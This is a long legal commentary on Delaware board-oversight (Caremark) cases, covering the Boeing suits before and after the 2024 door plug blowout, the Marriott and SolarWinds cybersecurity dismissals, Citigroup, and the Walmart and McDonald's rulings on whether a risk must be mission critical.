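Micheletti, David and Lindsay (2021), in *Skadden Discusses Recent Delaware Chancery "Caremark" Decisions*, list what Zurn found missing, and most of it matches the six facts in *Marchand*. The board had no committee directly responsible for airplane safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. Nothing required management to report on it, and when managers did, they passed on only good news. Unlike Marchand, the shareholders could also quote statements by the board suggesting it knew it should have had a system,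 so Zurn did not have to infer bad faith from silence alone.

Zurn also let the ignored-warnings claim proceed. The red flags were the first crash, of a Lion Air plane, and what came out about the 737 MAX afterward. No director could have missed a crash that killed everyone on board, so the dispute was about whether the directors knew their response was inadequate. According to the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, Zurn accepted the allegation that they were "aware or should have been aware" that it was inadequate. Slights used similar words in *Clovis*, and they are just as hard to reconcile with the requirement of bad faith here.

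The directors thought a fuller record would clear them. They stressed in the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that Zurn had ruled on partial evidence at an early stage. The case settled within about two months, so no court weighed the rest of the evidence.

### What the shareholders got in 2021

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Friedlander called this by far the largest settlement of an oversight suit in Delaware, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the transcript of a February hearing. The payment was only about 1% of the $23 billion that another shareholder's lawyer said Boeing had lost.

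That shareholder, Walter Ryan, objected that no director was paying anything personally. His lawyer noted that Dennis Muilenburg, the former chief executive, had left with $62 million, and argued that even $1 million from him would have deterred others. Friedlander answered that the insurance came to $550 million, more than the most likely defendants could pay themselves, and that a settlement funded by insurers would not include personal payments. Zurn approved the deal in March 2022.

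Friedlander also said that his own side would have found it very hard to prove that better oversight before the first crash would have kept Boeing from building and selling a defective plane. He thought the shareholders had a stronger claim that the directors should have seen the need to ground the fleet between the two crashes, but the damages for that would have been much smaller. The claim that the board had no oversight system was easier to plead, because the board had no committee or regular reports on safety, but at trial the shareholders would also have had to show what a committee would have changed.

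The settlement required Boeing to change how its board handled safety. At least three directors must now have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. The company also agreed to set up an ombudsperson program, through which employees who do safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can raise concerns in confidence. The FAA delegates some of its oversight to Boeing's own staff. In the 2026 opinion, Zurn credits the settlement with creating the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, but the lawyers at the hearing described changes to the charter of an existing committee.

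| | Before the crashes, as shareholders alleged | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for airplane safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Duty to report to the board | None; management reported when it chose | Reports to the committee at least twice a year, and word of significant incidents within 24 hours where practicable |
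| Discussion by the full board | Not regular | At every meeting |
| Bad news | Did not reach the board | Reports covered defects, FAA investigations and remedies that had not worked |

Zurn asked at the hearing how permanent the changes would be. The rule that the chair and chief executive must be different people went into the company's bylaws. Much of the rest went into the committee's charter and a set of governance principles. One of the shareholders' lawyers understood that the board could amend those itself.

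### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug flew off at 15,000 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the plane have an exit. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed the plane safely.

Four bolts should have held the plug in place. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To reach them, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed the bolts and opened the plug. They replaced the rivets but did not reinstall the bolts. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, nobody recorded the removal, and the plug was closed without a quality inspection.

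The safety committee met within a day and twice more over the following week. Members visited the factory on January 18. The FAA grounded 171 planes and then capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. In March it finished a special audit, which identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, including failures by Boeing and Spirit to follow quality-control requirements. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later called the production mistakes behind the blowout a symptom of "systemic nonconformance issues".

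Boeing already had a deferred prosecution agreement over the 737 MAX, in which the Justice Department put off a criminal case while the company met certain conditions. The department now concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. A federal court rejected the resulting plea deal, partly because it could not tell exactly what Boeing had done wrong. In 2025 the two sides agreed that the government would not prosecute and that Boeing would pay another $444.5 million to the families of those killed in the crashes.

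The audit's 97 findings describe serious problems at the factory, but they came two months after the accident. To hold the directors liable, the shareholders needed warnings from before the accident.

### When a report becomes a red flag

The new plaintiffs, three public pension funds, could hardly claim that Boeing's board had no oversight system, so they argued that it had received dozens of red flags and ignored them. They listed items from about three years of routine reports across 95 pages of their complaint, and told Zurn that the list was incomplete.

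Her opinion draws on a long line of earlier cases to explain what turns a report into a red flag. A shareholder has to plead specific facts on each of these points:

1. The warning reached the directors or, as in *Clovis*, was visible to a careful observer.
2. It was about illegal conduct or some other serious harm to the company. The ordinary risks of running a business do not count.
3. It called for action by the board. The need must be "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty".
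4. It pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. A sign that safety in general could be better is too loosely connected.
5. The directors consciously failed to act on it, knowing that this was a breach of their duty.

The shareholders' best material concerned Boeing's manufacturing records, which the company relies on to certify that a plane is fit to fly. Employees stamp each step to confirm that they have finished it properly. If they stamp work they did not do, or did wrongly, the records are false and an inspector can't rely on them.

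The directors knew this was happening. In early 2022, their safety committee read about "stamping allegations" and two plans to correct the problem. The annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 listed production and quality, including stamping, among the high-priority risks. Management said in 2022 that it had studied the causes and introduced mandatory training. A year later, it reported that noncompliance had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". It now blamed employee confusion and had stepped up training again.

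These reports plainly reached the directors and concerned compliance, but in Zurn's view they did not show a need for the board to act. She described stamping as a risk that management was "working up and iteratively addressing", and distinguished this from a red flag of "persistent noncompliance". This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because noncompliance that stays level for three years despite repeated training is persistent in the ordinary sense. She seems to mean that the directors could honestly leave the problem to managers who were still working on it. That is a reasonable conclusion about good faith, but it concerns the directors' response more than how clear the warning was.

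Records of removals were more closely related to the accident. FAA rules require a manufacturer to document each part it removes and replaces, and the workers who opened the door plug did not do this. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders said some of these letters and notices concerned removals, and they relied on a passage in the rejected plea deal about FAA actions since 2019.

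But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about. Zurn held that nobody had brought this warning to the directors' attention, and that the shareholders were using hindsight to find the connection in the reports. Zurn's ruling is harder on shareholders than Glasscock's in the AmerisourceBergen case, where he counted a Justice Department subpoena as a warning. The cases differ somewhat, since AmerisourceBergen's directors also knew of a whistleblower suit alleging particular violations. Still, directors have good reason to ask what a letter of investigation says when it comes from the regulator whose approval the whole business depends on.

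This defense might reward directors for not asking, because Boeing's directors would have lost it if they had read the letters and learned about the removals. They would probably have won anyway, though, because management would have shown them a plan for fixing the records, as it did with stamping.

### Warnings that failed one at a time

Many of the other reports concerned business risks. The directors had heard that Boeing was hiring in its "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades" and that its new workers lacked experience. They had also heard about rework (repairs to earlier defects) and "traveled work", which is done out of order because a plane has moved down the assembly line before a station finished with it. These conditions make mistakes more likely, but they are not illegal, and Zurn treated them as part of the risk of building planes.

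Other items looked more like legal problems, including debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, weak control of tools, and alleged retaliation against employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf. But the shareholders did not allege that any of these contributed to the door plug blowout.

Sorting the reports this way is a problem because the accident combined several of the things the directors had read about. A supplier had delivered a defective fuselage, Boeing had to rework it, and the workers lacked the relevant experience and kept no record of the work. Zurn set aside the reports on the supplier, the rework and the workforce as business risk, and those on recordkeeping for other reasons. She did not consider at any length whether the reports amounted to more when read together.

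In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden, partners at the law firm Fried Frank, contrast this with the 2025 Regions Bank decision, which accepted that several warnings could together form a red flag even if none did alone. Their note is the most skeptical law-firm commentary on the Boeing ruling. On Boeing's facts, I would not put too much weight on the contrast, because the reports also covered dozens of risks unrelated to the accident, and the four relevant ones are much easier to pick out afterward.

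### Why fuller reports should not mean more liability

Zurn also had a broader objection to the 95 pages, which came from the routine reporting that *Marchand* encourages and that the first settlement had partly required. She wrote that the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If nearly every problem in a board paper could count as a red flag, the directors who asked for the most information would face the most liability.

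This is a real danger because a cautious company would write vaguer papers if candid ones made lawsuits easier to win. Its directors would then hear that the audit "went well", as Blue Bell's directors did.

The protection also has a weakness. Several of Boeing's warnings counted for less because management had presented them with a remedy, and Zurn called these "yellow flags coupled with management's responses". Debevoise therefore sees value in recording the diagnosis of each risk, the person responsible and the response. That is sensible management, but a company could also do it for show, by attaching a plan to every problem before it reaches the board. By 2023 Boeing's plans for stamping had appeared in two annual reports, but the violations had not fallen.

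### The production targets

The shareholders' second theory did not depend on red flags. They said the board had approved production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally, and had put profit ahead of the law.

The Boeing shareholders modeled their claim on a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company. According to the complaint in that case, Massey's chief executive knowingly broke mine-safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. Directors who choose to break the law for profit are disloyal, however good their reporting system is. But the Boeing shareholders did not allege that the production targets themselves broke any law, and Zurn treated the number of planes to build each month as a business decision.

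The board papers also weaken their case. In April 2022 management expected to build 38 of the planes a month by the end of that year. By December it had moved the date to the middle of 2023, in a presentation that marked staffing, quality and the supply chain as risks. A board that put production ahead of everything else would probably not have accepted the delay. The papers show that the directors had some reason to think management was adjusting the schedule to conditions in the factory, though they do not prove that the slower schedule was safe.

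### NiSource's slow timetable

NiSource's directors had won with an imperfect system for a mission-critical risk before Boeing's directors did. NiSource, a gas utility, had a series of pipeline explosions, and its shareholders brought both kinds of oversight claim. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in June 2022 (Bookout, Joshi and Ranzini, 2022, *Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Because of Reporting Systems*).

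The no-system claim failed because the company's records showed that the board had a system for monitoring pipeline safety. The shareholders also argued that the directors had sought profit by breaking the law, since they did not spend enough to comply with safety rules. The court said the shareholders had actually alleged that the directors gave the company too long to carry out a compliance program. It called that decision "regrettable" but a "legitimate business decision".

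The alleged red flags either never reached the board or had too little to do with the explosions. One NiSource subsidiary's failure to comply with a broad regulation could not have alerted the directors to the specific danger at another subsidiary, where the explosions happened. Zurn relied on the case for the idea that reports of general risks may show that a monitoring system is working.

NiSource is in one way harder to accept than Boeing, because Boeing's managers were trying remedies that did not work, whereas NiSource's directors had chosen a slow schedule for safety work. The court would presumably have viewed the schedule differently if the shareholders had shown that it violated a legal deadline.

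### Reporting and results

After two crashes and a record settlement, Boeing's board had expert directors, frequent meetings and many reports. The factory still delivered a plane without the bolts meant to hold part of its fuselage in place, and the FAA found 97 alleged violations. If a board with that record can get a lawsuit dismissed before discovery, critics have some reason to call the oversight duty a formality.

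Yim and colleagues read the 2026 decision as a return to the older judicial view that oversight claims should rarely survive. Shapira (2022), by contrast, described the 2021 ruling as part of a new era of heightened oversight duties. Micheletti and colleagues found that five of 17 oversight claims had survived dismissal in the Court of Chancery in about two years.

Law firms that defend directors viewed the ruling more favorably. Wachtell Lipton (2026) called a documented, good-faith effort at oversight a "bulwark" against liability. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley emphasize that courts will not second-guess honest judgments about risk. Their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing and its directors in the case.

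Most of the difference between the two rulings comes from the facts. In 2021 the directors had no safety committee, and they failed to respond after a plane had crashed. In 2026 they had a working committee, and the shareholders could point to no comparable event before the blowout. A judge could have reached both results by applying the same rule. But the tone did change. The 2021 finding about what directors "should have been aware of" fits poorly with the 2026 opinion's emphasis that directors must know they are failing in their duty.

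Zurn's answer to the critics is that bad faith is a state of mind. A bad result shows that oversight failed, but not that the directors meant it to fail or did not care. She quoted an earlier ruling on the "vast difference" between a flawed effort to do one's duty and a conscious disregard of it. On this view, the law favors boards that ask for reports and discuss them because they are probably making the effort that the duty of loyalty requires.

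This is a correct statement of Delaware law, and it follows from *Marchand*. But judges have to infer directors' state of mind from their conduct, and the results directors know about are part of the evidence. One year without improvement in the stamping records would be weak evidence of bad faith, while ten years of the same report and the same promise of more training would suggest that the directors had stopped trying. The court did not say when between those points a board would lose its protection. The year and a half in the Regions Bank case offers little guidance because those directors appeared to have delayed compliance on purpose.

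Other bodies judged Boeing by its results. The FAA limited its production, and a federal court in Virginia let shareholders pursue claims over what the company had said about safety. The pension funds argued that directors facing those claims could not fairly decide whether Boeing should also sue over safety oversight. Zurn disagreed, because misleading investors about safety oversight is a different wrong from neglecting it, and because the federal court did not explain its findings about the directors' intent.

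Zurn dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot file the same claims again. An appeal would go to the Delaware Supreme Court. Zurn had recently joined that court and decided this case while sitting temporarily in her old one. Debevoise's note of August 31 mentions no appeal, but the shareholders still had time to file one.

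## Marriott and SolarWinds: data security that is critical but not required by law

Detailed federal rules govern how companies make food, drugs and airplanes, but most American companies face no such rules about protecting their computers, even if a break-in could ruin the company. Shareholders of Marriott, the hotel company, and SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, sued the directors after large hacks at both companies. In each case the judge agreed that data security was critical to the company but dismissed the suit, because the shareholders could not show that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law or had otherwise acted in bad faith.

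### What Marriott took over with Starwood

Marriott agreed in November 2015 to buy Starwood, another hotel group, mainly for its loyalty program. Marriott's directors ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk for 2016, but according to the complaint, they did not ask anyone to examine Starwood's security before the $13 billion deal closed that September. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since July 2014.

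Marriott discovered the intrusion in September 2018 and announced it on November 30. It estimated that about 500 million guests were affected, though its chief executive later said there were fewer than 383 million. The hackers had accessed passport numbers and payment card details.

Vice Chancellor Will (2021), in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Arne M. Sorenson*, described what the directors had heard in the meantime. In February 2017, internal auditors told the board's audit committee that Marriott's own cybersecurity needed improvement. Two days later, the chief information officer told the full board that Starwood had not required its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standards or to use tokenization, which replaces sensitive data with meaningless codes. He said Marriott would start fixing the lack of tokenization immediately, and he presented recommendations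 from the consulting firm PwC.

The full board next heard about Starwood's systems a year later. At that point, management expected to finish moving them to Marriott's standards in September 2019. Marriott found the hackers a year before that date.

The directors' failure to look into Starwood's security before the acquisition was probably the worst fact against them, but Will never decided whether it was a breach of duty because the claim came too late. The deadline to sue was at most three years after the closing, and the shareholder, a pension fund, missed it by about ten weeks. The fund had made a books-and-records request nearly 11 months before suing, but Will held that the request did not extend the deadline.

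### Security standards and the law

The board received regular reports and hired outside experts, so the no-system claim failed. For the ignored-warnings claim, Will looked for signs that the directors knew Marriott was breaking the law. The pension fund relied mainly on three sets of rules:

- **The card industry's standards.** Starwood's hotels did not have to follow them, and the board knew it. But card companies wrote these standards and financial institutions impose them by contract, so they are not law.
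- **The Federal Trade Commission Act.** The pension fund argued that a company that fell short of the card standards also fell short of what the commission expected. Marriott's directors replied that the commission requires only "reasonable" security. Will did not need to choose, because the complaint did not allege that the directors knew of any violation.
- **State laws on notifying customers.** A federal court had already let customers sue Marriott for taking more than two months to tell them about the breach. But the complaint did not allege that the directors knew what those laws required, or that they knew before November that the hackers had reached personal data.

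In October 2020 Britain's data-protection authority fined Marriott £18.4 million for data-security failures that it found had broken the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Will mentioned the fine in a footnote and pointed out that neither side had briefed it. She thought it made no difference, because nothing in the complaint suggested that the directors had intended or knowingly permitted the violation. The suit failed because the pension fund could not show that the directors knew of a violation, not because Marriott had broken no law.

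That knowledge is hard to show for data security. The law often requires "reasonable" or "appropriate" measures, so directors can read a long list of weaknesses without being told that the company is breaking the law. Drug companies get clearer notice. In a 2019 letter to Teligent, for example, the FDA called the company's products "adulterated", which is a legal term.

Will also emphasized that a hacker had caused the harm, writing that "Marriott was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator." But a company can be both if it lets a hacker in by breaking a data-protection law, and the British fine suggests that Marriott did. Her stronger point was that the directors had no reason to think management was neglecting the plan to fix Starwood's systems, though she conceded that the plan was probably too slow. Courts treated NiSource's slow pipeline program and Boeing's repeated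 training in much the same way.

She did write that cybersecurity had increasingly become "a central compliance risk" that boards should monitor.

### The SolarWinds software update

SolarWinds's directors had done much less than Marriott's. Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who had let the AmerisourceBergen suit proceed in 2020, summarized the shareholders' allegations in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022).

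The company's main product, Orion, needs access to a customer's computer systems to manage them. As early as January 2019, Russian hackers allegedly got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion. They hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and customers installed it during routine maintenance. SolarWinds learned of the attack, known as Sunburst, in December 2020. It had affected up to 18,000 customers, and the hackers' victims included the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

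The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between SolarWinds' stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack. Two committees were responsible for the subject, and one of them, the governance committee, heard a briefing from management in February 2019. Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2023) quotes the presentation as calling cybersecurity "mission critical to SolarWinds' business operations", four months before Strine used the phrase in *Marchand*. The committee added cybersecurity to its charter in April 2019, but the further discussion that the slides listed for January never took place.

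According to the complaint, the audit committee never discussed cybersecurity. After the shareholders sued, SolarWinds produced minutes that recorded a discussion in April 2020. It should have handed them over earlier, in response to the shareholders' books-and-records request. Neither committee reported to the full board about cybersecurity.

One SolarWinds password was "solarwinds123". An outside researcher found it on the public internet and warned the company in November 2019 that hackers could use it to put malicious software into the company's updates. Glasscock called the password "farcical", but the complaint did not allege that any director had heard about it.

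### Why the SolarWinds suit failed

Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide software online, though he called the phrase a "shibboleth". He then looked for a law that SolarWinds had broken. The shareholders' best candidate was the SEC's 2018 guidance, but it covered what companies disclose about cybersecurity, not how they secure their systems. The New York Stock Exchange's cybersecurity guide was not binding. He reasoned that, without a legal requirement, how much a company spends on keeping criminals out is a business decision.

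He also found that the directors had set up a minimal system, because both committees were real and one had discussed the subject. The committees could use their own judgment about what to pass on to the board. He thought a prudent director would have been concerned to hear nothing for 26 months, but he regarded not asking as only carelessness. The link between the committees and the board was "subpar", but the directors had not utterly failed to have one.

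The shareholders' appeal asked whether *Marchand* would have come out differently if Blue Bell's board had nominally given food safety to two committees that then did nothing about it. The comparison is uncomfortable for the directors:

| | Blue Bell | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for the risk | None | Two |
| What the committees did | – | One briefing and a change to a charter; perhaps one more discussion |
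| What the full board heard | Brief remarks that outside audits had gone well | Nothing |
| Binding rules on the risk | FDA food-safety regulations | None that the shareholders identified |
| Result | Claim proceeded | Claim dismissed |

The directors' best argument is that a briefing followed by a change to the charter shows some effort, while Blue Bell's minutes show none. Whether the law regulates a risk also affects what a court can infer about the directors' good faith. Directors who know that regulators police their product must know that someone has to check compliance. If no rule applies, it is easier to believe that they honestly left the subject to a committee. Glasscock seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that a missing system is not itself proof of bad faith, especially for risks outside positive law.

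That inference is weaker for directors who heard management's briefing that the risk was mission critical. But the complaint named only four such directors, and the shareholders needed to disqualify at least six of the board's 11 members.

In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Mike Bingle* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a one-paragraph order on May 17, for the reasons Glasscock had given. The justices did not explain how the result fits with *Marchand*. Glasscock had expressly declined to decide whether directors can ever be liable for failing to monitor a business risk, so the order does not settle that question.

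SolarWinds's shareholders might have done somewhat better after the 2025 Teligent ruling, in which McCormick looked for "some indicia of effectiveness" in a board's monitoring. But Teligent was breaking FDA rules, and they would still have had no comparable law to cite.

### Citigroup's subprime losses

The distinction between legal risk and business risk is older than *Marchand*. Chancellor Chandler (2009) applied it to Citigroup's losses in the financial crisis in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Citigroup had about $55 billion tied up in subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit. It had packaged risky assets into securities for investors, and some buyers could sell them back at the original price. In January 2008 it announced a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion.

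The shareholders said the directors had ignored clear warnings, including a 2005 newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of several mortgage lenders, and cuts to the credit ratings of mortgage bonds. Chandler replied that these were signs of a worsening market, not of misconduct at Citigroup. The board's audit and risk committee met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. He thought the shareholders were really complaining that the directors had made a bad bet.

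Delaware's business judgment rule protects directors from liability for business decisions that turn out badly. It presumes that they informed themselves before deciding, acted in good faith and honestly thought the decision would serve the company. Chandler explained that banks earn their returns by taking risks, and that a sound decision can still lose a fortune through bad luck. A judge who already knows about the loss can hardly tell bad luck from bad judgment. If directors had to pay for such losses, they would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. He added in a footnote that anyone who had foreseen the crash could have made money from it, and asked why directors who are liable for not predicting a crash should not also be liable for failing to profit from one.

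Directors do not have the same freedom to break the law, even if the crime would earn more than the fine, and Will cited the Massey Energy case for this rule. A court can therefore ask whether a board watched for lawbreaking without having to decide how much lawbreaking would have been reasonable.

Jennifer Arlen's *Directors' Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company's Cybersecurity* (2025) gives another reason, which concerns causation. Shareholders must show that proper oversight would have prevented the harm. Directors have to stop a crime they discover, but they may decide to accept a lawful risk, so better information about that risk might not have prevented the harm.

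Both reasons fit Citigroup better than SolarWinds. Subprime mortgages offered a return, so a board could have known about them and still wanted more. A password that anyone could guess offered the company nothing, and directors who heard about it would probably not have chosen to keep it. But most security measures cost money and slow people down, and no amount of spending removes the danger. The shareholders also accused SolarWinds of cutting its security budget, which is the kind of trade-off that Chandler wanted to leave to directors.

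Chandler accepted that a claim about business risk "may be possible" on some facts. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), a note from a law firm that had defended the bank's directors, described the ruling as both announcing and ending a duty to oversee business performance. Thirteen years later, Glasscock could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which such a claim might succeed, but he knew of no Delaware case that had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

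### The argument from "operational viability"

Shareholders who want a broader duty can point to the phrase "operational viability", which Strine used in *Marchand*. A hack that drives away customers threatens a company's viability, just as the listeria outbreak threatened Blue Bell's.

A strict test of positive law also produces odd results. Arlen points out that New York requires the financial companies it regulates to use encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. A New York insurer that skipped these measures would be breaking the law, while a software company that supplies the Pentagon might not be. The distinction between what is legally required and what is not also matters for AI companies, because statutes require only some of their safety practices.

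The argument has had little success in court. According to Arlen, Delaware's courts still confined oversight claims to legal risk in June 2025. Zurn then treated Boeing's staffing and supplier problems as business risk in 2026. The law professor Roy Shapira has argued that the duty should cover business risks that could do disastrous long-term damage to a company's reputation. Arlen objects that his proposal doesn't address the problem of causation.

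The argument is most convincing when a board has never considered a vital risk, because Chandler wanted to protect decisions and such a board has not made one. He quoted Allen's distinction in *Caremark* between a bad decision and "an unconsidered failure of the board to act". If SolarWinds had never given cybersecurity to a committee, Glasscock would have found it much harder to avoid the question. But a company can avoid such a failure with very little effort, so few shareholders are likely to find a case that fits the argument.

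### Misleading customers about security

Arlen, a professor at New York University, accepts that poor security is usually legal and looks for a different violation. Customers wanted assurance before they installed Orion on their networks. From late 2017 until 2020, SolarWinds said on its website that it followed a well-known federal cybersecurity framework and good password practices.

The company's own assessments allegedly contradicted this. According to the SEC lawsuit that Arlen cites, SolarWinds found itself deficient in three of the framework's five core areas in 2017, and in 2019 it could demonstrate compliance with only 6% of the 325 controls it checked under a program for government suppliers. Misleading customers about security can violate the laws against wire fraud and deceptive trade practices. If the customer is the federal government, it can also violate the False Claims Act,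 under which Blue Bell paid $2.1 million.

An oversight claim on this basis would have to show that:

- the company unlawfully misled its customers about its security
- being caught doing so threatened the company's long-term business
- the directors knowingly failed to oversee whether the statements were true
- the misleading statements caused the losses that the shareholders want to recover

In practice, directors would have to make management compare what the company told customers with its actual systems and report any serious differences.

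The argument would cover only part of the damage from a hack. Shareholders could recover fines, settlements and sales lost because customers felt deceived. They could recover the cost of the break-in itself only in the rare case where security was so bad that honest directors would have had to fix it, not just correct the website.

It would also apply to relatively few companies. Arlen thinks individual customers rarely leave over stolen names and addresses, because they assume criminals already have them, and she notes that Marriott's share price recovered quickly. Her argument is therefore of little use against a hotel company, but she suggests extending it to companies that mislead consumers about products that could kill many people.

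Her starting point is sound, since the laws against fraud are positive law. *Clovis* also helps her, because it let a claim proceed against directors who had apparently seen that the company was publishing inflated figures. But she goes too far in saying that SolarWinds's shareholders "likely would have prevailed" with this argument. She reasons that the statements were so far from the truth that the directors must either have known they were false or have failed to require reports. Glasscock had already treated a failure to ask for reports as carelessness, because two committees were responsible for the subject. He would probably have said the same about directors who never checked the website. The SEC's allegations, as Arlen recounts them, are mostly about what managers knew, and she acknowledges that the record does not show what the board did.

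SolarWinds's shareholders never made this argument, so the Delaware courts did not rule on it, and Arlen cites no other case that accepts it. Marriott's shareholder dropped its claims about misleading disclosures after a federal court found that the company had not misled investors about protecting customer data. A shareholder testing Arlen's theory would ideally have board papers showing that directors received a security audit that contradicted what the company was telling its customers.

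## Walmart, McDonald's and Regions Bank: must a risk be mission critical at all?

Data security was critical to SolarWinds, but its shareholders could name no law that specified how the company had to protect its systems. By contrast, the suits against the directors of Walmart, McDonald's and Regions Bank all involved conduct that the law forbids, but none involved a product on which the whole company depended. Walmart could have stopped selling opioids and stayed in business, and Regions has many sources of income besides overdraft fees. If the oversight duty covers only mission-critical risks, these directors should have been fairly safe. Two of the three suits survived anyway, and the third failed for a different reason.

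### Opioids at Walmart's pharmacies

Walmart runs more than 5,000 pharmacies. The division that includes them has brought in at least 8% of the company's annual revenue since 2011, and opioids are only part of what it sells. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023), in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters’ Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, still treated the rules on dispensing opioids as a core compliance matter.

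Those rules mattered more to Walmart than the share of sales suggests, for two reasons. A pharmacy needs a license from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to dispense opioids, and losing its licenses would have seriously harmed the company. Walmart had also settled with the DEA in February 2011, after the agency took action against it. The settlement required Walmart to build and maintain a compliance system for its pharmacies for four years from March 2011, which Laster called "specific and enforceable commitments to its primary regulator". An honest director might overlook a rule that affects one product among thousands, but would be less likely to overlook a four-year agreement with a federal agency.

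The law requires a pharmacist to refuse a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose, and to look into signs of one, such as early refills or a prescriber from another state. The directors allegedly learned that Walmart was not equipping its pharmacists to do this:

- In January 2012, a memo told two board committees that "[s]ignificant compliance issues remain unresolved". It mentioned a five-year plan, which would have finished two years after the settlement expired.
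- In March 2013, the audit committee heard that a tool for spotting suspicious activity had major problems. A related project was in trouble because Walmart had bought too little database capacity.
- In March 2014, the committee saw a photograph of scores of people queueing at 7 a.m., two hours before a pharmacy opened, with a very high number of prescriptions for oxycodone. The photograph was from July 2012.
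- In November 2014, the full board reviewed Walmart's compliance with the settlement. Walmart withheld the minutes as legally privileged.

The compliance team had received $11 million of the $40 million it thought it needed. Meanwhile Walmart was offering customers savings cards and coupons for opioids, and pressing pharmacists to fill prescriptions faster. Laster conceded that none of the documents about money led directly to the board and that there was "no smoking gun". But the documents were evidence of a motive, and he inferred that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law.

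Laster drew part of that inference from what Walmart had left out. The company had certified that it had handed over everything the shareholders were entitled to, but it had blacked out much of the material. Bringing pharmacies into compliance involves ordinary business decisions about staff and budgets, which are not privileged. Since the documents showed no such decisions, he inferred that the directors had talked to lawyers and done nothing else.

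He was uneasy about this result. He found it hard to believe that an outside director like Steven Reinemund, a former head of PepsiCo, would choose to break the law, and suspected that the redacted legal advice explained the board's conduct. If the lawyers had said that Walmart had done enough to satisfy the DEA, relying on them would probably protect the directors. If they had said that Walmart was breaking the law but an overworked regulator was unlikely to act, going ahead would be bad faith. No trial determined which advice the directors had received. The case settled for $123 million in December 2024, according to Berman Tabacco (2025), a law firm for one of the shareholders.

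### Same drug, same statute, different result

Until April 2018 Walmart also distributed opioids to its own pharmacies, and distributors have to report suspicious orders. The Justice Department alleged that Walmart reported only 2,014 of about 37.5 million orders between June 2013 and November 2017. Its backup distributor reported more than 13,000 from Walmart's pharmacies in the same period, though it shipped far less. When an order exceeded a fixed limit, Walmart shipped the permitted amount and passed the rest to another distributor. Laster thought this looked like a "blatant violation" of the law.

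He dismissed the distribution claims anyway, because the shareholders had no facts showing that any director knew about the practice. The lawsuits in 2016 and 2017 were a warning to the board, but management decided in November 2017 to leave the business. The dispensing and distribution claims involved the same drugs, statute and company, but they differed in what the directors knew and how the company responded. The importance of the risk therefore can't explain why only the dispensing claims survived.

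Laster suggested that a no-system claim about distribution might have had a chance. The compliance reports seemed to him designed more to deliver good news about training and policies than to alert the board to illegal conduct, much like the remarks about audits at Blue Bell. But the shareholders had not developed that argument.

### Harassment at McDonald's

In 2018 McDonald's workers filed coordinated harassment complaints with the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. Workers in ten cities held a one-day strike, and a senator wrote to the chief executive. The board also learned that the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had himself harassed employees. Sherry (2023) quotes the court as calling this "the most vibrant of red flags". In January 2023 Laster held that officers owe oversight duties too and let a claim against Fairhurst proceed. He dismissed it in March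 because the shareholders had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile.

McDonald's business does not depend on preventing harassment the way an airplane maker's depends on safe planes. *The Ramifications of The Delaware Court of Chancery’s McDonald’s Decision*, an article by Halper, Holloman and colleagues, compares the harassment claim with the company's own risk ratings. McDonald's reserved Tier 1 for risks "critical to McDonald's mission and values". It put "Respectful Workplace" near the top of Tier 2, which covered risks that could do lasting harm to the brand.

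In his March 2023 ruling on the directors, Laster wrote that a judge can more readily infer bad faith "when a red flag concerns an essential or mission critical risk", but that an ignored-warnings claim "is not dependent on" the warning being about such a risk. Later commentators rely on this passage, which Mondaq quotes. The rule follows from the requirement of bad faith, because a director who knowingly lets the company keep breaking the law is disloyal, whatever share of the business is involved.

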